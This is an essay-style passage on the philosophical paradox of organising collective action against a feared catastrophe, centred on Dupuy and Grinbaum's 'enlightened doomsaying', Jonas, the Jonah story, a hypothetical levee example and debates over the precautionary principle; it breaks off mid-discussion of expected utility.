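# Organising collective action around a future one does not want

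## The problem of organising around an unwanted future

Organising collective action around a future one does not want is a problem in ethics and the philosophy of time, and psychologists and political scientists study its practical side. It arises when a group faces a disaster that only joint action can prevent. The members must take the disaster seriously enough to act against it, and act on roughly the same understanding of what is coming. If they succeed, the disaster never happens, which means the future they organised around was never their future.

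The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum, his colleague at the École polytechnique in Paris, gave the problem its best-known form in *Living with uncertainty* (2005). They described the task as building a project around "a fixed future which one does not want", and added that people have to coordinate this through their social institutions. By a project they mean a common plan of action, and by a fixed future one that people treat as settled, like the past. That asks more of people than ordinary prudence. A householder who buys a smoke alarm thinks that a fire might happen, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum want people to think of the fire as something that will happen, because they doubt that a mere possibility moves anyone to make large sacrifices.

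A feared future is an unwanted one that people describe and believe in so that they will act to prevent it, whereas they describe and believe in a wanted future so that their actions will bring it about.

### The works behind the question

Dupuy drew on two German Jewish philosophers who had studied together at Marburg. Günther Anders (1902–1992) wrote about the atomic bomb, often in parables. In a 1972 book he retold the story of the Flood. His Noah is tired of warning about a catastrophe nobody believes in, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a wife or child may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that they have. When they ask when, he says tomorrow. He explains that he is mourning them today because nobody will be left to do it after the flood. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark so that the prophecy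 "may become false".

Hans Jonas, Anders's friend, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that modern technology calls for a new ethics concerned mainly with the future. Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* in 2002, and an English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, appeared in 2022. The French title names his proposal, enlightened doomsaying, which is to treat a catastrophe as fated in order to avoid it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy finds this proposal already in Anders's parable, where Noah speaks of the flood in the past tense and his neighbours start building. The parable illustrates such a response but is not evidence that real people would respond that way.

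The 2005 article shifted the idea's focus from the lone prophet to institutions, and from nuclear weapons to the climate. Dupuy and Grinbaum also published *Living with Uncertainty* (2005), a companion piece on nanotechnology that makes much of the same argument in nearly the same words.

### Three starting points, and how they stand now

Dupuy and Grinbaum began the climate article with three claims, knowing that others disputed each one. They did not argue for the claims, but wanted to work out what follows for someone who accepts all three.

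- The danger is real. Human activity is warming the planet, and nobody can exclude calamitous change unless emissions fall substantially and without delay.
- Its size is uncertain. Climate models could not tell in 2005 whether the planet would warm by 1.5°C or by 6°C by 2100.
- Knowledge of the danger has not led to adequate action by governments, companies or ordinary people.

Much of Dupuy and Grinbaum's argument rests on the second half of their claim about uncertainty. They wrote that about half of the forecast range of 1.5°C to 6°C came from not knowing which policies governments would adopt. Modellers usually treat policy as an external input, even though people's decisions depend partly on what they expect to happen and how unsure they are about it. So uncertainty about the climate affects policy, and uncertainty about policy makes the climate harder to predict. Dupuy and Grinbaum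 surmised, without citing evidence, that the wide range of forecasts may itself have had a paralysing effect.

The claim about inaction was a judgement on the climate policy of its day. The main international measure was then the Kyoto Protocol, which they considered much weaker than the danger required. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) now compares countries' pledges each year with the emissions cuts needed to stay within the agreed temperature limits. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming this century of 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under the policies then in force. Both figures were lower than a year earlier, but UNEP attributed part of the improvement to a change of method and expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another part. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the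 needle".

UNEP gave a harsher assessment in October 2026. It said that after "decades of insufficient mitigation action" (quoted in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026), the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. Keeping the excess as small as UNEP still thinks possible would require emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, but current pledges would cut them by only 5% to 8%, even if countries honoured them all. The projections also support the point about policy. UNEP expects 2.8°C by 2100 if present policies continue and about 2.1°C if governments meet every pledge and net-zero target, a difference of 0.7°C that depends on what people decide to do.

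Renewable energy has boomed since the Paris Agreement of 2015, coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than analysts had projected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The 2005 phrase "no serious action up to the challenge" is therefore too strong if it means that nobody has done anything serious, but still fair if it means that the action falls well short. Dupuy and Grinbaum took the shortfall as a sign that knowing about a threat is not enough to change behaviour. But emissions figures would look the same if governments knew of the threat, fully believed in it, and left the expensive cuts to their neighbours.

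### Jonas's difficulty about foresight

Even if people wanted to act on what is coming, they would first have to know what it is. Jonas found a difficulty in knowing this, and Dupuy and Grinbaum see that difficulty as the root of the problem.

Human beings can now start natural processes that would never have begun without them. Hannah Arendt called this acting "into nature" in 1958. Economists used to treat weather as the standard example of a shock from outside the human world, but people now partly cause it. Someone with that much power has a duty to find out what using it will lead to, and to choose accordingly. But these processes are too complex for anyone to foresee where they will go, so the power that creates the duty also makes it impossible to carry out. This conflicts with the principle, accepted by most moral philosophers, that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has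 a duty to do what they cannot do.

In a talk at Stanford in April 2005, Dupuy gave three reasons why more research would not remove the obstacle. Ecosystems absorb a great deal of damage and then change abruptly past some threshold, so the warning comes too late. Technical systems amplify small early accidents until the results look inevitable from the inside. And the future depends partly on what people will have learned by then, which nobody can know before learning it. The companion article on nanotechnology adds a case in which engineers deliberately give up control. Dupuy and Grinbaum expected designers of self-organising systems to consider themselves successful when their creations surprised them.

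How strict the contradiction is depends on how the duty is worded. In the climate article it is a duty to anticipate consequences "precisely", which nobody can do. In the Stanford talk and the nanotechnology article it is a duty to *try* to anticipate them, which anybody can do, so it does not violate "ought implies can". The looser wording still leaves a practical problem, since a sincere attempt at foresight may fail and the harm may be irreversible. Jonas's own response, which does not need exact foresight, was that people should look to the worst case and make sure that it never happens. He held that it had become irresponsible to weigh disasters of this size by their probabilities, as expected utility theory does. He also thought that people could learn from fear, because they often discover how much they value something only when they are afraid of losing it. He called this use of fear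 the "heuristics of fear". Enlightened doomsaying takes up both ideas.

The worst case is usually a singular event, meaning one with no series of similar events before it. An insurer can price house fires because thousands of houses burn every year. There are no past collapses of the global climate under industrial emissions from which to estimate a frequency, and nobody has a full list of the ways one could happen. Dupuy and Grinbaum use "catastrophe" in this sense, and also in the mathematicians' sense of a sudden jump in the behaviour of a system. Past experience gives little warning of such a jump, and without a precedent people have little to go on when they try to picture what is coming.

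### Bergson in August 1914

People fail to believe in some catastrophes even though they are not hard to foresee. Dupuy's main example is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Bergson was horrified, but also surprised at how easily the war had become real after years as only an idea. Before that day, he recalled, it had appeared to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible".

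If both words express an estimate of likelihood, Bergson was contradicting himself. They more plausibly describe two different states of mind. If asked, he would have said that war was likely, but he could not think of it as part of the same world as his desk and his newspaper.

To explain this, Dupuy borrows Bergson's idea that an artist creates the possible at the same time as the real. Nobody can identify a particular symphony as a possibility before a composer writes it, but once it exists, everyone agrees that it had been possible all along. Dupuy applies this idea to destruction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people said that the worst had now become possible, as though it had not been possible the day before. His point is that a catastrophe becomes possible in people's minds only by happening. He knows the common-sense objection that whatever happened must already have been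 possible, but it does not refute this point about belief. People also soon grow used to a catastrophe. Dupuy notes that less than a month after the attacks, the American authorities had to remind citizens how grave the attacks had been.

This creates two problems for anyone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe. People have to believe in the event before it occurs, which is when they find it hardest to do so. And if they do prevent it, the event that would have convinced everyone never happens, so their efforts look wasted. Dupuy observes that the public shows no gratitude to a prophet of doom whose prophecy comes true, and may even blame him for the calamity, while it laughs at one whose prophecy fails. Jonas had already objected to mocking alarmists whose disasters did not arrive, writing, "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

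Bergson's memory of the outbreak of war is limited evidence for this. He published it in 1932, eighteen years after the event, and it records one man's feelings. Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves acknowledge that people sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. Dupuy also goes beyond psychology and proposes a theory of time in which the future really is fixed. Bergson's account of how the outbreak of war felt gives that theory little support.

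### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast, in Dupuy and Grinbaum's strict sense, treats its object as a purely physical system. This is legitimate when announcing the forecast does not affect the outcome, as when an astronomer publishes the date of an eclipse. Climate scientists, however, publish their results partly in the hope that politicians and voters will respond, and if they do, their response will change the future climate.

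A public forecast of human affairs can therefore help to make itself true or false. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named the first kind the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Publishing a self-defeating forecast causes actions that make it false. For example, a radio station predicts heavy traffic on the main road, so drivers take other routes and the main road stays clear. Dupuy gives the subtler example of a stock-market bubble. If traders learned on good authority that prices would collapse on a certain day next month, they would sell at once and the crash would come earlier than forecast.

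People who organise around a wanted future need a self-fulfilling forecast. Dupuy's model is French state planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, who headed it in the early 1960s. The economist Roger Guesnerie summed up its aim as finding, through consultation and research, an image of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough to set off the actions that would bring it about. Firms that believed the plan's forecast of growth invested, and if all went well, their investment produced that growth.

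Dupuy and Grinbaum then adapted the formula to a feared future, whose image must be repulsive and credible enough to prompt the actions that would prevent it from coming true. This changes the position of the people who believe the forecast. Firms that trusted Massé's plan could hope events would prove them right, whereas people who organise against a catastrophe are working to make their own belief false, and they know this from the start if they understand what they are doing. Dupuy and Grinbaum conceded that such an enterprise seems "hobbled from the outset" by self-contradiction.

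## The paradox, premise by premise

The contradiction that Dupuy and Grinbaum conceded depends on four assumptions about how people come to act together. Their argument requires all four, although they did not number them.

1. People bear the cost of preventing a disaster only if they believe that it will happen.
2. To believe that it will happen is to take the disaster as part of the actual future, the one that is really coming, instead of as one possibility among several.
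3. The aim of the project is to stop the disaster from happening.
4. The members of a project take some future as given and steer by it.

Together, the premises mean that the members guide their actions by a future that contains the disaster while they work to produce one that does not. If they succeed, the future that guided them was never going to happen, so their success removes the basis of the project. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone could then say that people had formed a project and acted by fixing their sights on that future.

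Dupuy states the first premise in a weaker and a stronger form. In his Stanford talk, he said that anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has to believe in its *possibility* beforehand, but he also said that the main obstacle is people's inability to believe that the worst *is going to* occur. Only the stronger form produces a paradox. Someone who believes merely that a flood is possible can help to stop it and still have been right, since it could have happened. *Diabolical Diagramming* (2022), a philosophical article that reconstructs Dupuy's argument step by step, explains why he wants the stronger belief. People who picture many possible futures, some of them safe, can always suppose that they are already heading for a safe one, whatever they do.

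Anders's Noah, in mourning for neighbours who are still alive, acts out the second premise. He tells the crowd that "the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been", and that he has come to reverse time. In *Reasoning the Disaster*, Simmons (2016) distinguishes a prediction, which places an event in the future, from the future perfect, which imagines a still later moment when the event is already past. Noah asks his listeners to look back on the flood from that later moment. The carpenter who comes to his workshop, and a roofer who follows because he has seen rain over the mountains, accept the second and third premises together. They believe in the flood enough to start work that evening, and they work to prove Noah wrong.

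With an ark, however, the carpenter and the roofer can ensure that not everyone drowns, but they can't stop the flood, which may still arrive exactly as Noah announced it. So a feared future can include one part that people accept and another that they mean to prevent, and how far the paradox applies depends on which part guides their actions.

A river town deciding whether to raise its levee faces the problem on a small scale. Suppose the mayor announces that the river will flood the town within thirty years, and the council can fund the work only if the residents believe her. They do, and the work begins. Three difficulties may follow. The mayor's announcement may turn out false, which is a logical difficulty. The residents may lose their reason to continue once they expect to succeed, which is a motivational one. And once the work is done, it may seem never to have been needed, which is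 a difficulty of retrospect. Dupuy's statements of the paradox contain all three, often within a few lines of each other, but each needs a different answer.

### The logical version

In the twelfth year the river rises higher than the old levee and stops a metre below the top of the new one. The streets stay dry, so the mayor's announcement was false, though it would have been true if nobody had believed her.

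Simmons recounts Dupuy's main example of this, the biblical story of Jonah. God orders Jonah to prophesy against Nineveh, the Assyrian capital, but Jonah boards a ship for Tarshish instead. During a storm the sailors throw him overboard, and a great fish swallows him and later vomits him ashore. God repeats the order, and this time Jonah goes and announces that the city will fall in forty days. The people fast and repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah fled because he foresaw that his prophecy would cause the repentance that would make it false. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes a passage in which Dupuy gives the name Jonah to a whole series of such paradoxes, after both the prophet and Hans Jonas, whose names sound the same in French.

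Jonah may have had other motives. The Assyrians were Israel's fiercest enemies, and Simmons thinks Jonah did not want them saved. Jonah's own explanation in the Bible, quoted by Religion News Service, is that he knew God to be gracious and slow to anger. This partly fits Dupuy's reading, since Jonah did expect a pardon, but Jonah does not mention a fear of becoming a false prophet. The Ninevites' response is also a problem for Dupuy's reading. They believed the announcement, but they cannot have thought the city's fall was settled, because they fasted in the hope of escaping it. In the biblical text, their king asks only who can tell whether God will relent.

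The literary critic Terry Eagleton had drawn the logical point from the same story earlier, in *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah* (Eagleton, 1988). He uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between utterances that describe a state of affairs and utterances that get something done, such as promises. A prophecy of doom is phrased as a description, but its purpose is to make that description false. Eagleton concludes that "all good prophets are false prophets". Dupuy (2020), in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, reaches the same conclusion. To be effective, the prophet of doom must publicly announce a future that he knows his announcement will prevent.

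A false statement is not necessarily a contradiction. People often say false things with good results, and Dupuy grants that announcing a possible disaster to change behaviour raises no logical difficulty, as when the French road-traffic service tells drivers what the roads will be like if they do not change their plans. The contradiction appears only when someone claims to announce the future that will actually happen and also understands what the announcement is for. The mayor would then have to believe both that the town will flood and that it will not flood because she has said so. She can avoid holding both beliefs by lying to the residents or by failing to understand her own strategy, but neither helps residents who want to organise openly, with everyone aware of the plan.

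Dupuy's other example is the "killer judge", who kills people because it is written that they will commit a crime. He takes the figure from Voltaire's tale *Zadig* (1747), in which the hero travels with a hermit whose actions appal him. In the English retelling on the website Elfinspell, the hermit burns down a kind host's house and thanks heaven for it. They next stay with a charitable widow whose fourteen-year-old nephew is all she has to live for. Voltaire's hermit then drowns the boy in a river and explains that the boy would have murdered his aunt within a year and Zadig within two.

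The reason for the killing is a murder that the killing prevents. Dupuy finds the same puzzle in *The Minority Report*, Philip K. Dick's 1956 story about a police force that foresees crimes and arrests people before they commit them. The suspects protest that they have done nothing, the police answer that they were going to, and one officer remarks that it is not the future if somebody stops it. In the abstract of *Zadig’s paradox* (2019), Dupuy writes that any solution has to take account of a prophecy's effect on the event prophesied, and he thinks this holds for environmental catastrophe as well.

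Jonah's prophecy gave the Ninevites a motive to repent, and they could judge for themselves whether repentance was worthwhile. The hermit, the killer judge, uses his prediction to justify killing the boy, whose death makes the prediction impossible to check. The mayor's announcement motivates the residents to pay, and she also uses it to justify making them pay.

### The negative version of the planner's formula

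Dupuy states the logical problem most compactly by reversing the French planners' formula. In his version, planners would combine scientific forecasting with reflection on human goals to produce an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people block that future.

Even the positive formula contains what Dupuy and Grinbaum describe as a tension between optimism and credibility, because a rosier image is more attractive but harder to believe. Planners can deal with that by toning the image down until people both like it and believe it. No such adjustment helps in the negative version. To make people believe in the catastrophe, planners have to present it as a fixed part of the future, and the more firmly they do so, the less room they leave for preventing it, which is the purpose of the exercise.

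Suppose the town hires consultants to apply the negative formula. They draw streets under two metres of water, and the residents find the picture both horrible and convincing. Then someone reads out the consultants' brief at a public meeting, and everyone learns that the picture is meant to turn out false. Whichever outcome the residents now expect, their response will make that expectation false. If they expect a flood, they will raise the levee and the streets will stay dry. If they expect dry streets, then by the first premise they will not pay for the levee, and the streets will flood.

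This is why Dupuy thinks the formula refutes itself as soon as anyone states it. The planners' method works because the belief and the outcome agree. Dupuy says the prophet of doom has to solve a self-defeating problem with the means of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Dupuy himself repairs the formula by adding "barring an accident", so that the catastrophe keeps a small place in the future.

The refutation depends heavily on the first premise. The residents stop paying in the second case only because, by assumption, nobody pays to prevent a flood they do not believe is coming. If they would also pay to keep the streets dry, they could organise around the picture of dry streets, since believing in it would no longer lead them to neglect the levee.

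### The motivational version

Three years into the work, the new levee is half built and the residents begin to expect the town to stay dry. They were paying because they believed it would flood, and they have now lost that belief. Contributions fall, the work stops, and the river can still get in through the unfinished stretch. The residents' confidence caused this without anyone making a false announcement, and such confidence can arise well before anyone knows the outcome.

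The German philosopher Karl Jaspers described the pattern in 1949 with war in mind. As Dupuy quotes him, people who are certain of peace behave carelessly and unintentionally lead everyone into war, while people who are certain that war is imminent help bring it about through their certainty. He thought that only someone who sees the danger and never forgets it can act rationally to avert it.

Dupuy uses the second half of this against the collapsologists, a group of French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. One of them, Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse was certain to come around 2030, give or take a few years, and that human beings could now change its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that such writers discourage action just as much as people who trust that things will always work out. The residents will not build a levee if they are sure that none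 can save them, or if they are sure that the river will never rise. The first forecast may well then come true, while the second may turn out to be false.

Too much belief in the disaster is therefore no safer than too little, which is a problem for the strong wording of the first premise. *Diabolical Diagramming* lists two reasons Dupuy has for not letting people fix on the catastrophe itself. One is fatalism, and the other is that it is inconsistent to call an event fated and then escape it. In 2020 Dupuy complained that collapsologists had credited him with the maxim that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they hold it to be certain. He called the maxim absurd and accused them of confusing what is certain with what is necessary. The confusion is partly excusable, because he had often written that people must believe the catastrophe is coming.

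Eagleton's Jonah is a comic example of the same loss of motive. He reasons that God, being omniscient, already knows whether Nineveh will fall. The journey is useless if the city will fall and unnecessary if it won't, so he might as well stay at home. The reasoning fails because God may foresee that the city survives because Jonah went.

The residents who stop paying make a similar mistake. They expect a dry town because they expect to finish the levee, which gives them no reason to leave it unfinished. If they understand what their safety depends on, they have as much reason to work on the last day as on the first. People do sometimes forget this, and Jaspers's remark shrewdly describes how that happens, but it is a philosopher's maxim and doesn't show how often it happens.

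Individual residents are in a harder position than the town as a whole. If one of them expects the others to finish the levee, her contribution does matter less, and she may decide to keep her money. This temptation grows as everyone becomes more confident of success. It would arise in any joint project that also benefits people who do not contribute, and it requires no confusion about time or the future.

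### The retrospective version

Suppose the council finishes the levee, and in any year the river has a 1% chance of rising above the old one. The chance that it never does so in thirty years is 0.99^30, or about 74%. Even if the council judged the danger correctly, the water will probably not reach the part the town paid for in that time. If a councillor then asks what the 20 million euros bought, nobody will be able to point to a flood that the new levee stopped.

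Dupuy explains this metaphysically, arguing that an event which never occurs remains impossible. The same result follows from the figures without his metaphysics, because the residents cannot see what would have happened otherwise.

At the end of Eagleton's essay, Jonah is in the same position. He suspects that God meant to spare Nineveh all along and used him as an excuse. Even if he can persuade himself that his preaching saved the city, Eagleton writes, he "can never know whether he is doing anything or not". The lack of proof also gives the prophet an unattractive reason to want disaster. Religion News Service observes that only the destruction of Nineveh would have proved Jonah a true prophet, and draws the moral that prophets of doom secretly want their worst predictions to come true.

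The same lack of evidence lets people claim credit they don't deserve. Voltaire's hermit can say that he prevented two murders, and nobody can show that he didn't. A mayor who had invented the danger to win a building contract for her brother could point to thirty dry years just as an honest mayor could. Jonas was right that a predicted disaster may fail to occur because of the warning, but it may equally be that there was never any danger. Anyone judging the warning has to look at the evidence the mayor had when she gave it.

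How badly a project suffers from this depends on whether the prevention leaves the danger visible. In the twelfth-year flood, the river left a muddy line on the new levee, above the height of the old levee, and anyone walking along the bank could see that the town had needed the new one. The levee stopped the damage but left the danger visible, as Noah's ark would have done. If the town had instead restored wetlands upstream so that the river no longer rose, there would have been no line to see. Cutting emissions is like restoring the wetlands, because the better it works, the less people see of what they avoided.

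### Insurance, vaccination and what remains

Ordinary insurance is a counterexample to the first premise. Householders insure against fire without believing that their house will burn down. If a flood would do 400 million euros of damage and the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%, the town's expected loss is roughly 104 million euros, counting one flood and ignoring interest. That is more than five times the cost of the levee, so the residents can likewise think a flood unlikely and still have a strong reason to pay. On these figures, the mayor was not justified in announcing that the flood *will* come, and she did so only because she accepted the first premise.

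Dupuy could reply that insurance premiums are small and familiar, whereas cutting emissions on the scale he has in mind would change how people live. He could also reply that a singular event has no past record from which to price the risk. Together, these replies narrow the premise to action that would change how people live, taken against unprecedented dangers. The evidence that Dupuy and Grinbaum offer does not establish even this narrower premise. They cite a study of floods in India, which found that damage kept rising despite timely forecasts because people were indifferent to the warnings, and a study of the Ruiz volcano in Colombia, where mudflows caught people by surprise despite accurate risk assessments and an intensive public education campaign. These cases show that a correct warning is often not enough, but not that people must believe a disaster is certain before they will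 act. Nor are floods and volcanic eruptions unprecedented.

Vaccination programmes count against the fourth premise. The officials who run a measles programme work to prevent an epidemic without taking it as given. They estimate how many children would fall ill if vaccination stopped, set a target for how many to vaccinate, and watch the number of cases. The outcome they reject serves as their standard of comparison, and a year without measles does not undermine the estimate of what would happen without the vaccine. Dupuy could again reply that measles has a long record, unlike a collapse of the climate. The lack of a record makes the comparison less reliable, but planners still need not regard either the epidemic or the collapse as their actual future.

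The logical version therefore holds only for people who accept the second premise and insist on announcing the catastrophe as the one future that will come. This is a serious problem for enlightened doomsaying, which requires such an announcement, but not for most prevention. The motivational version holds up as a claim about psychology, and is most plausible where the sacrifices are large and each person can leave them to others. The retrospective version is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what people must believe or take as given. It depends only on the fact that nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen, however voters respond to that.

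Vaccination has the same problem. Parents who have never seen a child with diphtheria may reasonably wonder what the injection is for. Health officials can point to places where vaccination lapsed and the disease came back, just as the river town could point to a neighbour downstream that left its levee alone. Governments that stabilised the climate would have no such comparison, because there is no other Earth where warming continued.

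## Whether warnings, precaution and probabilities are enough

The mayor of the river town could have avoided a false announcement by adding a condition. She could have told the residents that the river has about a 26% chance of flooding the town within thirty years if they leave the levee as it is. This would be a conditional warning, which states what will happen if nothing is done, rather than a prediction of what will happen. If the residents then raised the levee and the streets stayed dry, they would not have proved her wrong, because she made no claim about a town with a higher levee.

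Once the residents act, the mayor's warning becomes a claim about what would have happened if they had not, and that claim can still be true or false. The muddy line on the new levee is evidence for it, but if the residents had restored wetlands instead, there would have been no line to check. Making the warning conditional therefore removes the logical difficulty, but it can still be hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was right.

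Dupuy accepts the logic of ordinary prevention. In his Stanford talk, he says that someone who announces a catastrophe in order to avert it is only describing what the future would have been without preventive measures. The announced future is a possible world that never becomes actual, so it does not have to match what happens. But he objects that a merely possible world moves nobody to act, because people can always suppose they are heading for a safer one.

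This is a claim about motivation, so analysing the idea of possibility cannot settle it. A test would compare people who hear that a disaster will come unless they act with similar people who hear only that it will come. Dupuy and Grinbaum report no such test. They cite psychologists who found that people have trouble reasoning through several branches at once, but someone can find that hard and still fear the worst branch. Their Indian example, if anything, counts against them, because people there also ignored forecasts of floods that were actually on their way. People don't ignore every conditional forecast, either. The French traffic service in Dupuy's example would be pointless if drivers never changed their plans, although leaving home two hours earlier is a much smaller sacrifice than the ones he has in mind.

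### The Barnier law and the charges against it

The precautionary principle was the best-known official method for dealing with dangers that scientists suspect but have not confirmed. France wrote it into its environmental law in 1995 with the Barnier law, which Godard and Lagadec (2003) quote in French in *Crises et précaution*. Under this law, a lack of certainty, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, "must not delay the adoption of effective and proportionate preventive measures" against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment, at an economically acceptable cost. Dupuy attributed the same wording to the Maastricht treaty in his Stanford talk, but the 2005 article attributes it to the Barnier law.

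Dupuy and Grinbaum's main criticism is that the law, by referring to the knowledge of the time, treats every uncertainty as epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a gap in someone's knowledge, which more research might close. Objective uncertainty comes from the nature of the system, or from limits that no human observer can escape. Dupuy and Grinbaum think uncertainty about the climate is objective, because ecosystems have hidden thresholds and because people are part of the system they are trying to predict.

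Dupuy considers the objection that the uncertainty may be only ignorance, since an infinitely powerful calculator could work out which face of a thrown die will land upwards. He replies that no research programme will turn human beings into such a calculator. Their finite powers are permanent, whereas their knowledge changes from year to year. He also observes that research can make a decision-maker less certain by uncovering complications nobody had suspected.

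Even if all this is true, it doesn't weaken the law much. The law forbids governments to use uncertainty as an excuse for delay, which is equally sensible whether the uncertainty is temporary or permanent. Permanent uncertainty causes trouble only for governments that adopt a measure provisionally and promise to review it once the science is settled.

The word "proportionate" is a more awkward problem. Dupuy and Grinbaum ask how anyone can work out a proportionate response without knowing how much damage to expect. Officials would not know what adequate prevention costs either. If the cost turned out to be unacceptable, the law would give them no way to choose between protecting the economy and preventing the catastrophe.

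The last charge against the precautionary principle is that authorities may not know what they do not know. In standard epistemic logic, someone who does not know a fact knows that she does not know it. Real people are often unaware of their ignorance, which Dupuy compares to not noticing the eye's blind spot. Authorities who are unaware of a danger cannot tell that they should take precautions against it. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that the principle refutes itself when applied to itself.

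Dupuy did not think finer categories of risk would help. In 2004 he complained that people had drawn so many distinctions between proven, potential, hypothetical and conjectural risks that nobody understood anything any more. He singled out the draft of France's constitutional charter for the environment, which distinguished precaution from prevention against a "certain risk".

### Godard's defence of proportion

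The economist Olivier Godard, who wrote the half of *Crises et précaution* that deals with precaution, argues that officials can respond in proportion to a danger without knowing the exact damage. They weigh how serious the harm could be and how much safety the government has undertaken to provide against the cost of each measure, including any benefits people would have to give up. They also consider how plausible the danger is on the scientific evidence. They then choose from a scale of measures that runs from monitoring and research, through public information, taxes and special licensing, to suspension and an outright ban. A bare conjecture may justify monitoring, while agreement between models and observations may justify something much stricter. Godard's scale gives officials a way to defend one response as more fitting than another, though he does not supply the coefficient that Dupuy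 and Grinbaum ask for.

He largely accepts the point about unknown dangers as a limit of the principle. Precaution, he writes, applies between ignorance and proven risk, and can do nothing about ignorance itself. French law similarly frees producers from liability for harm that science could not have detected when they put a product on sale, except for some products derived from the human body. Enlightened doomsaying has the same limit, because people cannot treat a catastrophe as fated if nobody has thought of it. According to a summary in the futures journal Futuribles, Godard also argued that proportionate precaution passes a "reflexivity test", meaning that people who apply it to itself still reach balanced decisions over the longer term. That is a reason to adopt the principle, but it does not help officials recognise dangers they are unaware of.

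Godard also criticises Jonas's rule, which forbids any action that could end humanity, whatever its benefits and however unlikely the outcome. The rule helps people choose only if some actions could end humanity, others could not, and people can tell them apart. Yet Jonas held that science can never fully foresee the distant effects of technology. People can therefore never be certain that an action will not lead to ruin in some way they have missed, and Jonas tells them to treat such possibilities as certainties when they decide. Every action, including holding back, then counts as potentially ruinous, and the rule forbids them all. Godard calls this *nivellement par le pire*, levelling down to the worst.

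A follower of Jonas could avoid this objection by counting only dangers backed by positive evidence, but she would then be grading dangers by their plausibility, as Godard recommends. The objection applies less to Dupuy, because he asks people to fix on one particular catastrophe, but he still needs some way of choosing it. The river town might fix on a flood or on an explosion at a chemical works upstream, and it can spend its 20 million euros only once. To choose between them, the council has to compare how likely and how harmful they are before it treats either as fated. Godard (2006) later argued in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* that the various forms of catastrophism are not self-consistent, giving special attention to Jonas and Dupuy. In his view, precaution differs because it combines early action with provisional and proportionate measures.

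Godard offers an explanation for why people often demand stricter measures the less they know. Suppose officials consider only possible harms, ignore the benefits, and keep every hypothesis that nobody has refuted. Early on, many hypotheses remain, and some of them are terrible. Research later eliminates most of these. The danger therefore looks worst when people know least about it, simply because of how the officials set up the question. *On the Precautionary Principle* (Godard 2026) still presents this as one of three notable contributions by economists to the French debate. Anyone who picks an image of the future because it is repulsive enough to make people act risks the same mistake.

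There is little practical experience by which to judge the precautionary principle. Sainteny (2021), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, argues that French law defines it narrowly, that legislators and courts rarely apply it, and that people blame it for decisions that had nothing to do with it. He also stresses that it requires rigorous and continuous assessment of risks. In this respect it is closer to Dupuy and Grinbaum's own method, in which institutions keep revising their forecasts, than one would expect from their criticisms of it.

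### Scenarios and the open future

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask how a plan would fare in each, without trying to predict which will come. Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the approach to two French thinkers. In the 1950s the philosopher Gaston Berger coined the noun *prospective*, on the model of "retrospective", for a new way of relating to the future. In 1964 Bertrand de Jouvenel contrasted *facta*, things already done, with *futura*, things still undone, and said that "there can be no science of the future". He called the possible futures *futuribles*. A river authority using this approach might imagine heavier rainfall in one scenario and drained marshes upstream in another, and check how levees of different heights would perform in each.

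Dupuy and Grinbaum's complaint that modellers treat policy as an outside input applies to scenarios too. An analyst chooses an emissions policy, runs the climate model and reads off the temperature, without allowing for how publishing the result may change the policy. Dupuy and Grinbaum also accuse scenario users of confusing two reasons for having more than one scenario. The future may be open because people have yet to make it, or it may merely be unknown to them. A council can ask hydrologists for the probability of heavy rain, but it would be odd to ask them for the probability that the council itself will vote to raise the levee.

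These are fair criticisms of many models, but they do not show that planners should work with a single future. A modeller can let policy respond to published forecasts and still run the model under several assumptions about rainfall or technology. Anyone choosing a policy also needs to be able to vary it as an input to the model. UNEP's comparison of warming under present policies with warming if governments keep their pledges is useful to those governments because it leaves their decision open.

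In a review for *Futuribles*, a journal about possible futures, Delannoy nevertheless recommended Dupuy's book as a challenge to colleagues whose field discourages them from thinking that the worst is bound to happen.

### Paying to avoid a loss one does not expect

Expected utility theory requires a probability for each outcome, even for one-off events. In 1921 the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight independently distinguished risk, where observed frequencies supply the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In the 1950s the American statistician Leonard Savage avoided this distinction by treating probabilities as descriptions of a person's own choices, which mainly have to be consistent with one another. If a ticket that pays 100 euros if there is a flood is worth exactly 1 euro to someone, her subjective probability of a flood is 1%, at least when the sums are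 too small to affect how she values money.

Suppose a householder thinks she has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 euros, and she can remove the danger entirely for 50. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 euros, so the payment is worth making even though she is 99% sure the loss won't occur.

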